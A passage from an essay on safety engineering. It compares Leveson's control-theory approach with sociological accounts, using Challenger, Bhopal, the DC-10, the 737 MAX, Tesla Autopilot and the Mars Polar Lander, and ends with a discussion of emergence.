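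But if people drift in this way while nothing goes wrong, there is a strong reason to study ordinary work. Leveson cannot imagine why investigators would spend time on how things usually go right, because "we know that before the accident occurred". Designers, however, know only how they meant people to work. Before the drain fire that Kletz described, the written instructions called for flameproof sheets but everyone used polythene, which anyone watching the work could have seen.

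Leveson's own cases also support this point. She describes outpatient surgery units that introduced checklists, staffing ratios and pauses before procedures. Doctors and nurses often waive these because they slow the work down, but an analyst who looked only at the rules would think these controls were in force. The investigation into the missing medicine depended on learning that the nurse had left it out before without harm. Investigators who use Leveson's methods well do study normal work. Unlike Hollnagel, they keep a particular hazard in mind as they do so, which seems the better way to decide what to look at.

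### Rules that stop people adapting

Hollnagel's stronger argument against control from above is that nobody can prevent failures by constraining how people vary their work, because the same variation produces the good results. Leveson calls this an overgeneralisation. A pilot with twenty seconds to avoid a crash needs a practised response and has no time to reason from first principles. She agrees that people should be able to adapt, and says engineers keep them in systems for that reason.

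The reactor's blanket instruction illustrates Hollnagel's worry. If the managers had given the operators the same instruction as the computer, to touch nothing until they had found the fault, an operator who noticed the rising temperature would have had to break a rule to prevent the release. The constraint that there must be enough cooling for the reaction, however, leaves the operators free to choose how to provide it. Leveson's approach is most convincing when the constraints leave this kind of freedom. A company that turns each constraint into a page of detailed steps may lose that advantage.

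Someone has to decide when an operator may depart from procedure. Leveson and colleagues observe that operators who ignored procedures have prevented some accidents and caused others, and that usually only hindsight shows whether ignoring them was right. They use this to argue against the high-reliability theorists, who trust front-line judgement. It is also a problem for the people who write the procedures, since they are even further from the event.

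### The *Challenger* launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch unless the O-rings were at 53 °F (12 °C) or warmer. The forecast for the next morning was very cold. Training slides from NASA (2021) record NASA manager Larry Mulloy's response: "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and NASA launched *Challenger* in the morning. It broke apart little more than a minute later, killing all seven people on board.

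The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying that decision, and later worked for the board that investigated the loss of another shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003. Her explanation in *System Effects* begins long before the teleconference. Hot gas first damaged an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight. The design did not allow for this, but engineers analysed the damage and judged it tolerable, and the shuttle kept returning safely. Each decision to fly became a precedent for the next. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept as normal what they would once have treated as a departure from the rules.

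Engineers could miss the warnings without being lazy or dishonest, because the warnings were much less clear at the time than they looked afterwards. When a flight with damage was followed by one with less, engineers thought they had solved the problem. Some damage happened in such unusual conditions that nobody expected it again, while other damage was so frequent that it seemed to be a normal part of how the machine worked.

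Vaughan adds two conditions that kept this going. One was a "culture of production". NASA depended on Congress for its budget and needed to keep to its schedule. It would ground the shuttle for an obvious danger, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to fully study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to survive. The other was "structural secrecy", in which an organisation's structure hides how serious a problem is even though nobody conceals the facts. Before every flight, NASA held a four-level Flight Readiness Review that was formal, adversarial and open to all. But the upper levels relied on analysis from the lower ones, which provided evidence that the damage was acceptable, so the review confirmed the mistake each time.

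Leveson and colleagues describe *Challenger* as a failure of control at several levels. The O-ring did not keep the gas in, and NASA had inadequate controls over its launch decisions and its response to outside pressure. The joint's backup O-ring made the managers overconfident, though the cold affected both rings. In *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld stress that NASA's safety staff were no longer involved in the decisions. No system safety engineer took part in the teleconference. In Leveson's terms, the managers had a false model of the joint, and nobody with the standing to correct it was giving them feedback.

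The two accounts differ over how much feedback was missing. Vaughan writes that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring problem and its history. The people at the top learned of it along with the judgment that it was safe to fly, and more reports of the same kind would have brought them the same judgment. On the night before the launch, however, some feedback was missing. The presidential commission found that managers tended to deal with problems themselves instead of passing them up the hierarchy. Leveson's account fits that night well, but Vaughan's better explains the years before it and why experienced people could hear the engineers' warning and find it unreasonable.

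Leveson could restate Vaughan's findings in her own terms, since a safe landing is also feedback and can mislead. But an analyst who drew NASA's control structure in 1985 would have found a review at each level, with reports going up to it, and could easily have approved the structure. To find the fault, the analyst would have had to ask what people at NASA had come to mean by "acceptable".

The Challenger accident only partly fits Perrow's theory. The two O-rings illustrate his doubts about backups, but engineers predicted the accident the night before, so it was hardly an incomprehensible interaction. High-reliability theory fits better. A shuttle on the ground is in a safe state, so the power to stop a launch is like the sailor's power to abort a landing, and it meets Leveson's own test for decentralising a decision. Studying success, as Safety-II recommends, would have helped only if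 people had examined how each flight succeeded, which would have revealed scorched seals. Merely counting the 24 flights NASA had completed without losing a shuttle would have reassured them.

### What NASA should have changed

Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld want a safety organisation that has a direct link to decision-makers, is independent of project managers, and has communication channels to most parts of the agency. A safety engineer would then have been on the call, with the authority to object. Leveson would also examine earlier decisions about the joint. NASA could have looked for a design that sealed in cold weather, or made a minimum temperature a condition of launch.

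Vaughan also wants independence, and supports the *Columbia* board's proposal for a technical authority funded separately by headquarters and not responsible for cost or schedule. But she thinks NASA had to change at three levels together: how engineers and managers interpret warnings, how the agency is organised, and what the White House and Congress demand in return for funding. She would have sociologists and anthropologists observe the agency from inside and report on its habits, with new observers every year so that they don't come to share its outlook. Leveson's control structure has the legislature at the top, so her analysis can include political pressure, although NASA could not impose a safety constraint on Congress.

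NASA reorganised after *Challenger*. It set up a new safety office at headquarters, as the commission had recommended, but didn't give it direct authority over safety staff elsewhere in the agency, who were still funded by the activities they checked. Budgets fell and NASA cut safety jobs again. In 2003 it lost *Columbia* after a piece of insulating foam hit the wing. Foam had been coming loose since the first shuttle flight. NASA never quite created an independent safety office, so its experience is not good evidence against such offices, but it is evidence that an agency can follow much of the sensible advice it receives about its control structure and still end up with nearly the same weaknesses.

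### Organisations are not thermostats

Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld give an example that explains some of the difficulty. In 1981 NASA set up a panel, drawn from its safety organisations, to review new hazards on the shuttle. The shuttle programme asked to send advisers. After a few years the advisers became members, and then they began to lead the panel. By 2000 the programme's representatives outnumbered the safety engineers, and the chair came from the programme's own office. The panel could by then review only problems that counted as unfamiliar, which excluded the foam. Someone also proposed taking away the safety engineers' votes, but dropped the idea after an uproar.

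The most important sociological objection to Leveson is that control theory assumes a controller with a goal and a process with none. A thermostat fits this assumption because the room it heats cannot influence how the temperature is set. In an organisation, both the controllers and the people they control have careers, budgets and opinions, and some of them can change the control structure itself.

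*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes the current version of the case, mainly for the AI industry. It repeats the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers treat culture like an operating system that somebody can install. NASA's response to the *Columbia* report shows what she means. In December 2003, NASA invited companies to bid to fix its culture and gave them about three weeks to respond, later extended by ten days. It wanted data on cultural change within six months and a transformed culture within 36 months. According to Vaughan, the winning company sent out a survey, which 40% of staff answered, and began training managers to listen and engineers to speak up. The schedule pressure and the distribution of power did not change.

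Incentives can also make feedback ineffective even when it arrives on time. About two and a half years before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its risk department found in a test that the bank was vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. According to Kroll and colleagues, the department then changed the assumptions in its model, and the bank kept the risk. A diagram of the bank's controls would have correctly shown the risk department sending reports to managers, but not the incentives that made this feedback ineffective.

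Letting people object is not enough either, since *Challenger*'s engineers did object. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which appointing a team member as devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew the dissent was part of the procedure. A critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some power over the decision. Kroll and colleagues apply this to AI companies, where a security test is of little use if leaders routinely release products that fail it.

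Leveson has answers to some of this. Her idea of control already covers culture, and she and Cutcher-Gershenfeld agree that trying to change a culture without changing its surroundings will fail. Her diagrams can also represent change over time. Leveson and colleagues simulated NASA's later programme to return to the moon, from Congress down to the engineers, and found that hurrying development shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because of the extra rework, and greatly harmed safety. Managers found this surprising and persuasive. Her methods can therefore represent pressure and may sometimes help people resist it, but they can't make managers willing to act on the results.

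Kroll and colleagues are closer to Leveson than their criticism suggests. They side with her in the dispute over whether extra controls add more danger than they remove, provided that people derive the controls from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against it. They recommend trying STAMP on AI systems, but worry that the more detailed the analysis, the more readily people will assume that a system that passes it is safe.

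Kroll and colleagues also give an example of an organisation that partly limits its own discretion. Google and other internet companies use an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate in a service over some period. A service that must work 99.9% of the time has a budget of about 43 minutes of failure in 30 days. Once the engineers have used that up, they delay new features until the service is stable again. Google's textbook on the method claims that this takes the politics out of the argument between the people who run a service and the people who want to change it. Kroll and colleagues think it moves the politics earlier, because leaders commit themselves before they know which launch they will have to postpone. Leaders can still overrule the limit, but they have to explain themselves afterwards.

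The method is easier to adopt for breakdowns than for accidents, because an internet company loses money whenever its service is down, while a dangerous plant may run profitably for years. For *Challenger*, the equivalent would have been for NASA and Thiokol to agree on a minimum temperature for the seals before anyone saw a forecast. Leveson would call that limit a safety constraint, and a sociologist would ask who could waive it and what consequences they would face for doing so.

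## Individual accidents or system hazards

NASA could have set its temperature limit before *Challenger* flew. More often, people write a safety rule after an accident and must then decide whether it should only prevent the same events from recurring or address the underlying hazard.

### Where the chain stops

Investigators usually explain an accident as a chain of events. At the batch reactor, the chain ran from the false signal through the low water flow to the open relief valve. An engineer who sees an accident as a chain looks for a way to interrupt it. Leveson gives the example of a pressurised tank that bursts because moisture has corroded the metal. The owner can coat the metal, make it thicker, fit a diaphragm that bursts before the tank does, or put up mesh screens to catch the fragments.

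Leveson agrees that this works well for simple physical accidents. But a chain of events tends to leave out whatever isn't an event. For example, the owner may have planned to lower the pressure as the tank aged and then kept it high to save money. The plant may have changed over the years so that people now work beside the tank.

The "root cause" is the first event in the chain. Since every event has earlier causes, investigators must choose where to stop, and Leveson thinks the choice is arbitrary. They may stop at a familiar kind of event, a broken rule, or something they know how to correct. They may run out of information, often when they reach a person, because it is hard to trace causes through someone's mind. They may also stop at a cause because it doesn't embarrass anyone important.

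At Bhopal, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, which gives off a lot of heat when it meets water. A worker washing out some pipes had closed the valves between the pipes and the tank, but nobody had inserted the safety disc that should have backed up the valves in case they leaked. According to Leveson, the company and the Indian government both blamed the worker. But inserting the disc was the maintenance department's job, and the maintenance sheet didn't mention it. A supervisor should also have overseen the washing, but the company had abolished the post to cut costs. An investigator could stop at any of these and call it the root cause, but that wouldn't explain why the company had disconnected the refrigeration unit, which would have prevented such a severe explosion however the water got in.

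People also disagree about how to explain why one event led to another. In 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali in Colombia needed to steer towards a radio beacon called Rozo. A pilot typed "R" into the navigation computer, which selected a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains and crashed. One investigator might say that the pilot was in a hurry and didn't check. Another might point out that the printed chart listed Rozo as "R" while the computer required the full name, or that the airline hadn't warned its crews about duplicate identifiers. These explanations are all true, but they lead to different remedies.

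Whether something is officially called a cause can have serious consequences. In 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. Earlier incidents on the same type of aircraft had involved the flight control computers, but nobody had officially called the computers a cause, so airlines were advised but not required to modify them. China Airlines had decided to wait until the computers next needed repair.

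Leveson's rejection of root causes is reasonable, but it doesn't tell a company what to fix first, and her method leads up through managers and regulators with no obvious place to stop. It may be more useful to ask whether the hazard could still arise if the company repaired only a given link in the causal chain. At Bhopal, the disc would have kept out the water from those pipes, but water from anywhere else would still have reached a tank without refrigeration.

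### The DC-10's cargo door

Leveson uses two accidents to show what can happen when a company stops too early. In June 1972 the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the passenger floor collapsed, damaging the control cables that ran through it. By luck, the pilot, Bryce McCormick, had worried about this kind of damage and taught himself to fly the plane using only the engines, and everyone survived.

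The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and looked for a way to stop handlers from forcing it. But the door could look properly closed from outside when it wasn't, and the cockpit warning system could fail. Investigators from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, recommended changing the design. So did the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't impose rules, and engineers at the subcontractor that had designed the fuselage.

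In March 1974 the cargo door of a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris. The floor collapsed, cutting the control cables, and 346 people died. McDonnell Douglas blamed the ground crew again, but this time the FAA ordered changes to every DC-10. In 1975 it also required all wide-bodied jets to withstand a hole of 20 square feet (1.9 square metres) in the fuselage. That rule addresses the hazard because it applies whether the hole comes from a badly closed door, a bomb or a crack.

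### Why a good record proves little

Death counts are weak evidence of whether a manufacturer's response to an accident has worked, as simple arithmetic shows. For almost two years after Windsor, anyone who judged by deaths would have thought the manufacturer's response had worked.

Suppose a hazard arises once in every 100 hours of operation, and that conditions are bad enough to turn it into a fatal accident once in every 1,000 times. After 10,000 hours, or a little over a year of continuous running, the hazard has arisen about 100 times. The chance that none of those occasions led to an accident is

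0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The managers therefore have a 90% chance of seeing no accidents, although the system has been in danger about 100 times. They would have to run it for about 69,000 hours, or eight years, before an accident became more likely than not.

Suppose they now make a change that halves how often the hazard arises.

| Over 10,000 hours | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
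| Times the hazard arises | about 100 | about 50 |
| Chance of no accident | 90% | 95% |

There will probably be no accidents in either period, so counting them won't show whether the change helped. Counting hazards will show a drop from about 100 to about 50, which is unlikely to be chance. Accident counts can also make a useless change look good. If the managers respond to an accident with a change that has no effect, they still have a 90% chance of getting through the next 10,000 hours without another.

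The arithmetic supports Leveson's warning that people can learn the wrong things from success, but she goes too far in treating such learning as folly. If the system in the example ran for a million hours without an accident, the managers could reasonably conclude that they had overestimated the danger, because the chance of such a record would be less than one in 20,000 if their estimate were right. But few organisations have that much experience with a system before they or someone else changes it. A company with 500 such systems would get the evidence much faster, but it would also have an accident about every 200 hours.

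Counting hazards is also a problem, because somebody has to notice and report them. Leveson describes industries in which government agencies or insurers rewarded groups with the fewest accidents and incidents. Reported incidents fell but serious accidents rose, because people hid the minor events that would have shown them what to fix.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020), every 737 MAX had two sensors to measure this angle, but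 Boeing designed MCAS to rely on only one, contrary to an FAA requirement.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A sensor had wrongly indicated a high angle of attack, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. The Jakarta Post reported in *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) that Indonesian investigators found several causes, including design errors and a lack of information about how to deal with failures in the control system.

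*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee, gives a detailed and very critical account of what followed. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. The FAA clearly understood the hazard, because it warned that one wrong sensor reading could lead to repeated nose-down commands and "possible impact with terrain". But for the moment it only required crews to follow an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which included switching off the system that moved it. Neither Boeing nor the FAA named MCAS, and Boeing had never told pilots that the aircraft had it.

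The directive did not make the hazard rarer, because a sensor could still fail and MCAS would still respond by pushing the nose down. At best, it made crews more likely to survive when this happened, provided they recognised the problem while several apparently unrelated alarms were going off. The FAA assumed in its guidance that a pilot would react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds, but in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the outcome "catastrophic". The committee's staff found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test.

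On 3 December the FAA completed a risk estimate that predicted about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix MCAS. The FAA expected the fleet to grow to 4,800 aircraft. The committee's staff say the estimate covered 30 years and allowed for the emergency directive, but the Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) reports that it covered about 45 years and assumed no improvements after the Lion Air crash.

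The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, long before the aircraft could be expected to have fifteen crashes. On the committee's figures, the estimate works out at one crash for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft (4,800 × 30 ÷ 15). About 390 aircraft flying for seven months is some 230 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash before the fix was roughly one in 40. That was still a large risk to take with an airliner full of people, but it helps explain why officials thought they could wait for the fix rather than ground the aircraft.

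The estimate depended heavily on the assumption that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. If one in ten had responded incorrectly and everything else had stayed the same, the chance of another crash before July would have been about one in five. The Lion Air crash also gave the FAA a reason to doubt its result. One accident is weak evidence about a rate, but this one was a better warning than the calculation. Boeing had delivered roughly 240 of the aircraft before the crash. Even if all of them had been flying since the first one entered service 17 months earlier, the fleet would have flown at most about 340 aircraft-years. For the estimate to be right, either Lion Air had been very unlucky or the directive had made such crashes about 28 times rarer.

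On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. A single sensor had again triggered MCAS. The FAA then grounded the aircraft, which removed the hazard completely but left airlines unable to fly the planes.

The FAA defended itself partly by saying it had never ignored the danger. An FAA representative told the Washington Examiner, in *Clear from the beginning*, that the agency had known from the start that an unsafe condition existed, and that such analyses often overstate the danger. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that "pilots are part of the system" and that the agency relied on them to do certain things. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found weaknesses in the method. According to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*,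 the FAA's guidance on risk assessment was ten years old, and its engineers lacked measurable data on how people behave.

Boeing and the FAA intended to deal with the hazard, and Boeing began changing the software soon after the first crash. Their mistake was to treat a reminder to pilots as good enough until the new software was ready, and to let deliveries of nearly 150 more aircraft go ahead before then.

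### Autopilot and crossing trucks

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was travelling on Autopilot at 74 mph (119 km/h) near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across its path. Neither the car nor its driver braked. The car went under the trailer, which tore off the car's roof and killed its driver.

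The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) names the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause. Investigators calculated that the two drivers could have had up to ten seconds to see each other. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. Tesla hadn't designed Autopilot to recognise crossing traffic. The owner's manual said its steering function was meant for highways with entry and exit ramps, where nothing crosses, but the driver could also turn it on elsewhere.

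Tesla responded that September by changing the warnings. The first warning would now appear after two minutes if a driver travelling above 45 mph with no vehicle ahead took both hands off the wheel. A driver who needed three warnings would lose the steering function for an hour or until they restarted the car. These changes dealt with the most striking feature of the Williston trip, the long periods without hands on the wheel. But drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with clear enough lane markings, including roads with crossing traffic.

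On 1 March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 hit a truck that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. The car went under the trailer and lost its roof, and the driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, published in January 2020, counts 34 side roads and driveways along the surrounding five miles of highway. The driver had switched on the steering function 9.9 seconds before the crash, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. Tesla had by then greatly shortened the delay before a hands-off warning, but at that speed the first warning would still have come only after about 25 seconds. Even a ten-second delay would have been too long to produce a warning before the crash.

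After the Williston crash, the NTSB had recommended that manufacturers prevent drivers from using driver-assistance systems in conditions they weren't designed for. Five other manufacturers gave replies that the NTSB found acceptable, but Tesla never officially replied. During another investigation, Tesla told the NTSB that the driver decides where the system is suitable, and that Autopilot is safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver pays attention. An attentive driver would probably have avoided both crashes, but the NTSB had already pointed out that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs their intervention. A safety measure that relies on drivers' constant attention is weak for the same reason as the reminder to 737 MAX pilots.

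The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, had closed its own investigation of the Williston crash in January 2017 without finding a defect. Automatic braking systems of the time weren't designed for crossing traffic, so nothing had malfunctioned. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to find a way to check that manufacturers limited the use of their systems. NHTSA replied that it had no current plans to do so, but would act if it found a "defect trend" or a system that did not perform as designed. The NTSB rated this reply unacceptable and later listed NHTSA's inaction among the factors that contributed to the Delray Beach crash.

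Waiting for a trend means relying on accident counts, which makes more sense for cars than for a single chemical plant because millions of cars produce evidence quickly. But NHTSA couldn't tell whether Autopilot made crashes with crossing trucks more common without knowing how far people drove with it and on which kinds of road. The NTSB identified the lack of such data as a safety issue in 2017. In the meantime, anyone who read the manual and the Williston report could see that drivers were using Autopilot where Tesla had said it shouldn't be used.

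### What accidents can teach

Accidents are still worth investigating, because analysing hazards in advance requires assumptions, and an accident can show that one of them is false. In June 2016 a Boeing employee asked what would happen if MCAS received faulty angle-of-attack data, and an engineer replied that it would shut down immediately. Boeing missed this chance to discover the mistake, and the Lion Air crash later showed that the engineer's answer was wrong.

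The crash also led Boeing to review, in December 2018, how it had developed MCAS. Its engineers had identified wrong sensor data as a possibility but had not included it in their analysis of single and multiple failures. They had also assumed that repeated activation was no worse than a single one. The inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. A longer list of hazards would not necessarily have helped, since Boeing had already identified the relevant failure and dismissed it.

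Aviation is the best example of an industry that learns by investigating accidents. Leveson calls its reduction in accidents spectacular and credits the NTSB with investigating the few that still occur, to find out why the existing controls did not work. But she regards investigation as a small part of safety engineers' work. Airlines and regulators were also improving designs, training and the reporting of minor incidents, so the fall in accidents doesn't show how much investigation achieved by itself.

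Investigating an accident can also reveal the hazard behind it. The Paris crash led to the rule about holes in the fuselages of wide-bodied jets, and the Williston crash led the NTSB to propose limiting where drivers could use Autopilot. The NTSB made that proposal in a report that names a probable cause, the kind of label Leveson distrusts. A good investigator can start with one chain of events and still recommend something that would prevent many others. Investigators had also recognised the DC-10's design problem after Windsor, when nobody had died. In all three cases somebody had identified the hazard before the second accident, but the people with the power to remove it chose not to or took too long.

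### The costs of controlling hazards

Before an accident, a company has many possible hazards to consider, and the list may have no natural end. It is easier to say which one the company should have removed once two similar accidents have happened. By 2020 the NTSB had also investigated crashes of Teslas on Autopilot, one into a stationary fire engine and another into a roadside crash barrier. Tesla could have treated crossing trucks, stationary vehicles and barriers as separate hazards, but removing one would have left the others in place, and it would have had to keep adding to the list. Or it could have named one broad hazard, such as a car moving towards an obstacle that neither the car nor the driver has noticed. That covers every obstacle, but it is harder to eliminate than a narrow hazard because Tesla would need a car that can detect every obstacle or a driver who never looks away.

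Removing a hazard can also mean losing something useful. If Tesla had restricted Autopilot to roads without crossing traffic, drivers on Florida's other highways would have lost a feature that some of them used every day, and they might not have been safer. The ten miles of road around the Williston crash site had 84 crashes in the five years before the report, four of them fatal, and people driving without automation also fail to notice trucks. The case for the restriction is strong mainly because Tesla itself had said the system wasn't meant for such roads, and because drivers could still have steered the car themselves.

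In medicine the loss can be greater. Leveson notes that leaving a patient untreated may be as dangerous as giving a risky treatment, so a hospital cannot simply eliminate the treatment's hazards. MCAS, like the locks on cockpit doors, introduced a new hazard. Boeing had added it to address the new engines' effect on handling. The head of the American Airlines pilots' union testified that Boeing also wanted the aircraft to feel like older 737s so that airlines could spend less on training.

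A company can use probabilistic risk assessment to choose which hazards to deal with first, but the FAA's estimate shows that the result can depend heavily on one guess about people. Companies and regulators should be much more reluctant to use such estimates as a reason to leave a known hazard alone. When an accident has just shown that the hazard is real and a fix is months away, the regulator should have to justify letting people keep using the system.

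### Engineers already look for hazards

American aerospace engineers developed the discipline called System Safety in the 1950s to cope with the growing complexity of military aircraft and missiles. By Leveson's account, its practitioners have always concentrated on preventing hazards, even though they still explain accidents as chains of failures. Yet she sometimes presents the choice between accidents and hazards as one between old and new ways of thinking about safety.

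Targeting hazards does not require socio-technical control either. After the Lion Air crash, the measures aimed at pilots left MCAS unchanged, whereas changing the software would have dealt with the hazard. After the Williston crash, Tesla tried to make drivers more attentive. It could instead have stopped them from using Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic, since its cars already used satellite positioning and map data to identify the type of road.

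## Components or emergent properties

Changing one program would have dealt with the hazard on the 737 MAX, and changing another could have kept Autopilot off roads with crossing trucks. It seems odd that engineers can restore safety by changing a single part if, as Leveson claims, safety is an emergent property that comes from how the whole system interacts. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "emergent", which people use for at least three different claims.

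### Three claims in one word

One claim about safety as an emergent property is that it is relational, so a part is safe or unsafe only in a particular setting. Another is that safety is hard to predict, because people who know every part well may still not foresee what the parts will do together. The strongest claim is that safety is irreducible, so nobody could work out whether a system is safe even from complete knowledge of its parts and their connections.

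Most of Leveson's examples support the relational claim. A gun, for instance, is as reliable in a crowded shopping mall as in an empty desert, but less safe. The automatic door that suits an office but not a train supports the same claim. These examples are convincing, but they involve nothing that is hard to predict or impossible to derive. Whether a key opens a door also depends on the lock, but a locksmith can work out the answer by measuring the two separately.

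The certification company DNV, in *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1*, holds that components do not possess safety, and that studying them outside the system will not reveal whether it is safe. Both points have parallels in the example of the key, but neither shows that an engineer who studied the components and their context together would fail to find out. The safety engineer Peter Ladkin (2022), in *Examples of Emergent Safety-Related Properties*, links emergence to "often-unanticipated interactions", which is closer to the claim about prediction.

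Leveson's book also calls properties that emerge at some level of complexity "irreducible" at that level, although she accepts that biologists can eventually explain the shape of the apple in her example. These statements are consistent if she means only that the shape can't be expressed in the terms used to describe the cells. Kroll and colleagues understand emergent properties in much the same way, as properties that people can describe simply for the whole system but only awkwardly for its parts. For example, "these two aircraft are too close together" is a short sentence, but stating the same fact in terms of the position of every rivet would take an extremely long description. Engineers have good reason to prefer the short sentence, but they could in principle derive it from the long description.

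### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers have terms for the difference between the second and third claims. In *Varieties of Emergence*, David Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from the truths about a lower level, and weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected, given the principles that govern the lower level.

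Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a colour-blind scientist might know every physical fact about the brain and still be unable to deduce what it is like to see red. But someone with unlimited powers of reasoning who knew all the physical facts, and all the facts about consciousness, could deduce everything else, including chemistry, biology and economics. Presumably they could also deduce whether a chemical plant will explode.

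He also rejects a looser definition, which calls a property emergent if the whole has it and none of the parts do. Filing cabinets and decks of cards have many such properties, so the definition doesn't single out anything interesting. Some statements about safety and components come close to this definition.

Mark Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, gives a stricter test for the weak kind. Let P be a state of the whole system and D the rule by which its parts change from one moment to the next. Then:

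P is weakly emergent ⇔ someone can derive P from D and the external conditions, but only by simulation

The external conditions include the system's starting state. Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. One pattern of five living cells, the glider, moves one square diagonally every four steps, so anyone can work out where a glider on an empty grid will be after four million steps without running the game. Another pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, throws off debris in all directions, and as far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run the game.

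Bedau describes strong emergence as "uncomfortably like magic", because the whole would have powers over its parts that did not come from the parts. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection to his own version by the philosopher Jessica Wilson and others, who say his test is about what people can know, not about the world. In *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) also distinguishes a weak and a strong form, and considers only the weak one compatible with the view that everything is physical. Engineers do not need to settle this argument, since they have to run the simulation in either case.

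None of Leveson's examples requires strong emergence. Her method, STPA, would be useless if safety were strongly emergent, because analysts who use it reason from what each controller may do to whether a hazard can arise. Some safety problems may well be weakly emergent. *Emergent Misbehavior*, by the computer scientist John Rushby, mentions phantom traffic jams and network routers that synchronize with one another. Simulation is a natural way to study such effects, and Leveson and her colleagues used it to study schedule pressure at NASA. But many of the accidents in her book, including the one she uses to introduce the subject, are far easier to derive than these effects.

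### The Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander arrived at Mars on 3 December 1999, and its controllers never heard from it again. It sent no data during the descent, so nobody can be certain what happened. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a board to investigate. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that there is little doubt that the probable cause was the engines stopping too early.

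Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over. The software therefore read each sensor 100 times a second and treated two positive readings in a row, from any one leg, as a landing. JPL reconstructs the sequence roughly as follows:

1. About 1,500 metres up, while the lander was still on its parachute, the legs swung out. The movement made a sensor signal contact for a few hundredths of a second.
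2. The signal lasted for two readings, so the software recorded that the leg had touched down. It could not yet stop the engines.
3. About a minute later, the radar detected that the lander was 40 metres up. The software looked for faulty sensors by checking whether any was signalling contact. The false signal had ended long before, so the sensor passed.
4. The software was now allowed to stop the engines, and the record of a touchdown was still in its memory. It stopped them.

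John Casani, who had chaired the board, said in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* (2000) that the lander would have been falling at 13 metres per second when the engines stopped and would have hit the ground at 22, compared with 2.4 in a normal landing.

Tests after the loss made this explanation very plausible. Engineers twice deployed the legs of a similar lander in a chamber as cold as Mars. The false signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test and 16, 12 and 25 in the second. With a reading every 10 milliseconds, a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings, while one shorter than 10 never does. Each test therefore had one leg whose false signal was certain to stop the engines.

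The engineers had tested the software with a sensor stuck permanently on, and it correctly ignored that sensor. The lander could probably have handled a broken sensor, but not a working one that gave a false signal for a fortieth of a second.

The accident isn't weakly emergent by Bedau's test, because it can be derived without a simulation, in a few steps, from how the sensors behave, how the software stores a reading and when the legs deploy. By Chalmers's looser definition, whether it is emergent depends on whose expectations are considered. Someone who knew both the sensors and the code could have predicted the crash by hand. A test on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signals, but nobody recognised their importance. Two weeks later, the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent when the software engineers met to review the touchdown code.

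### Whether anything failed

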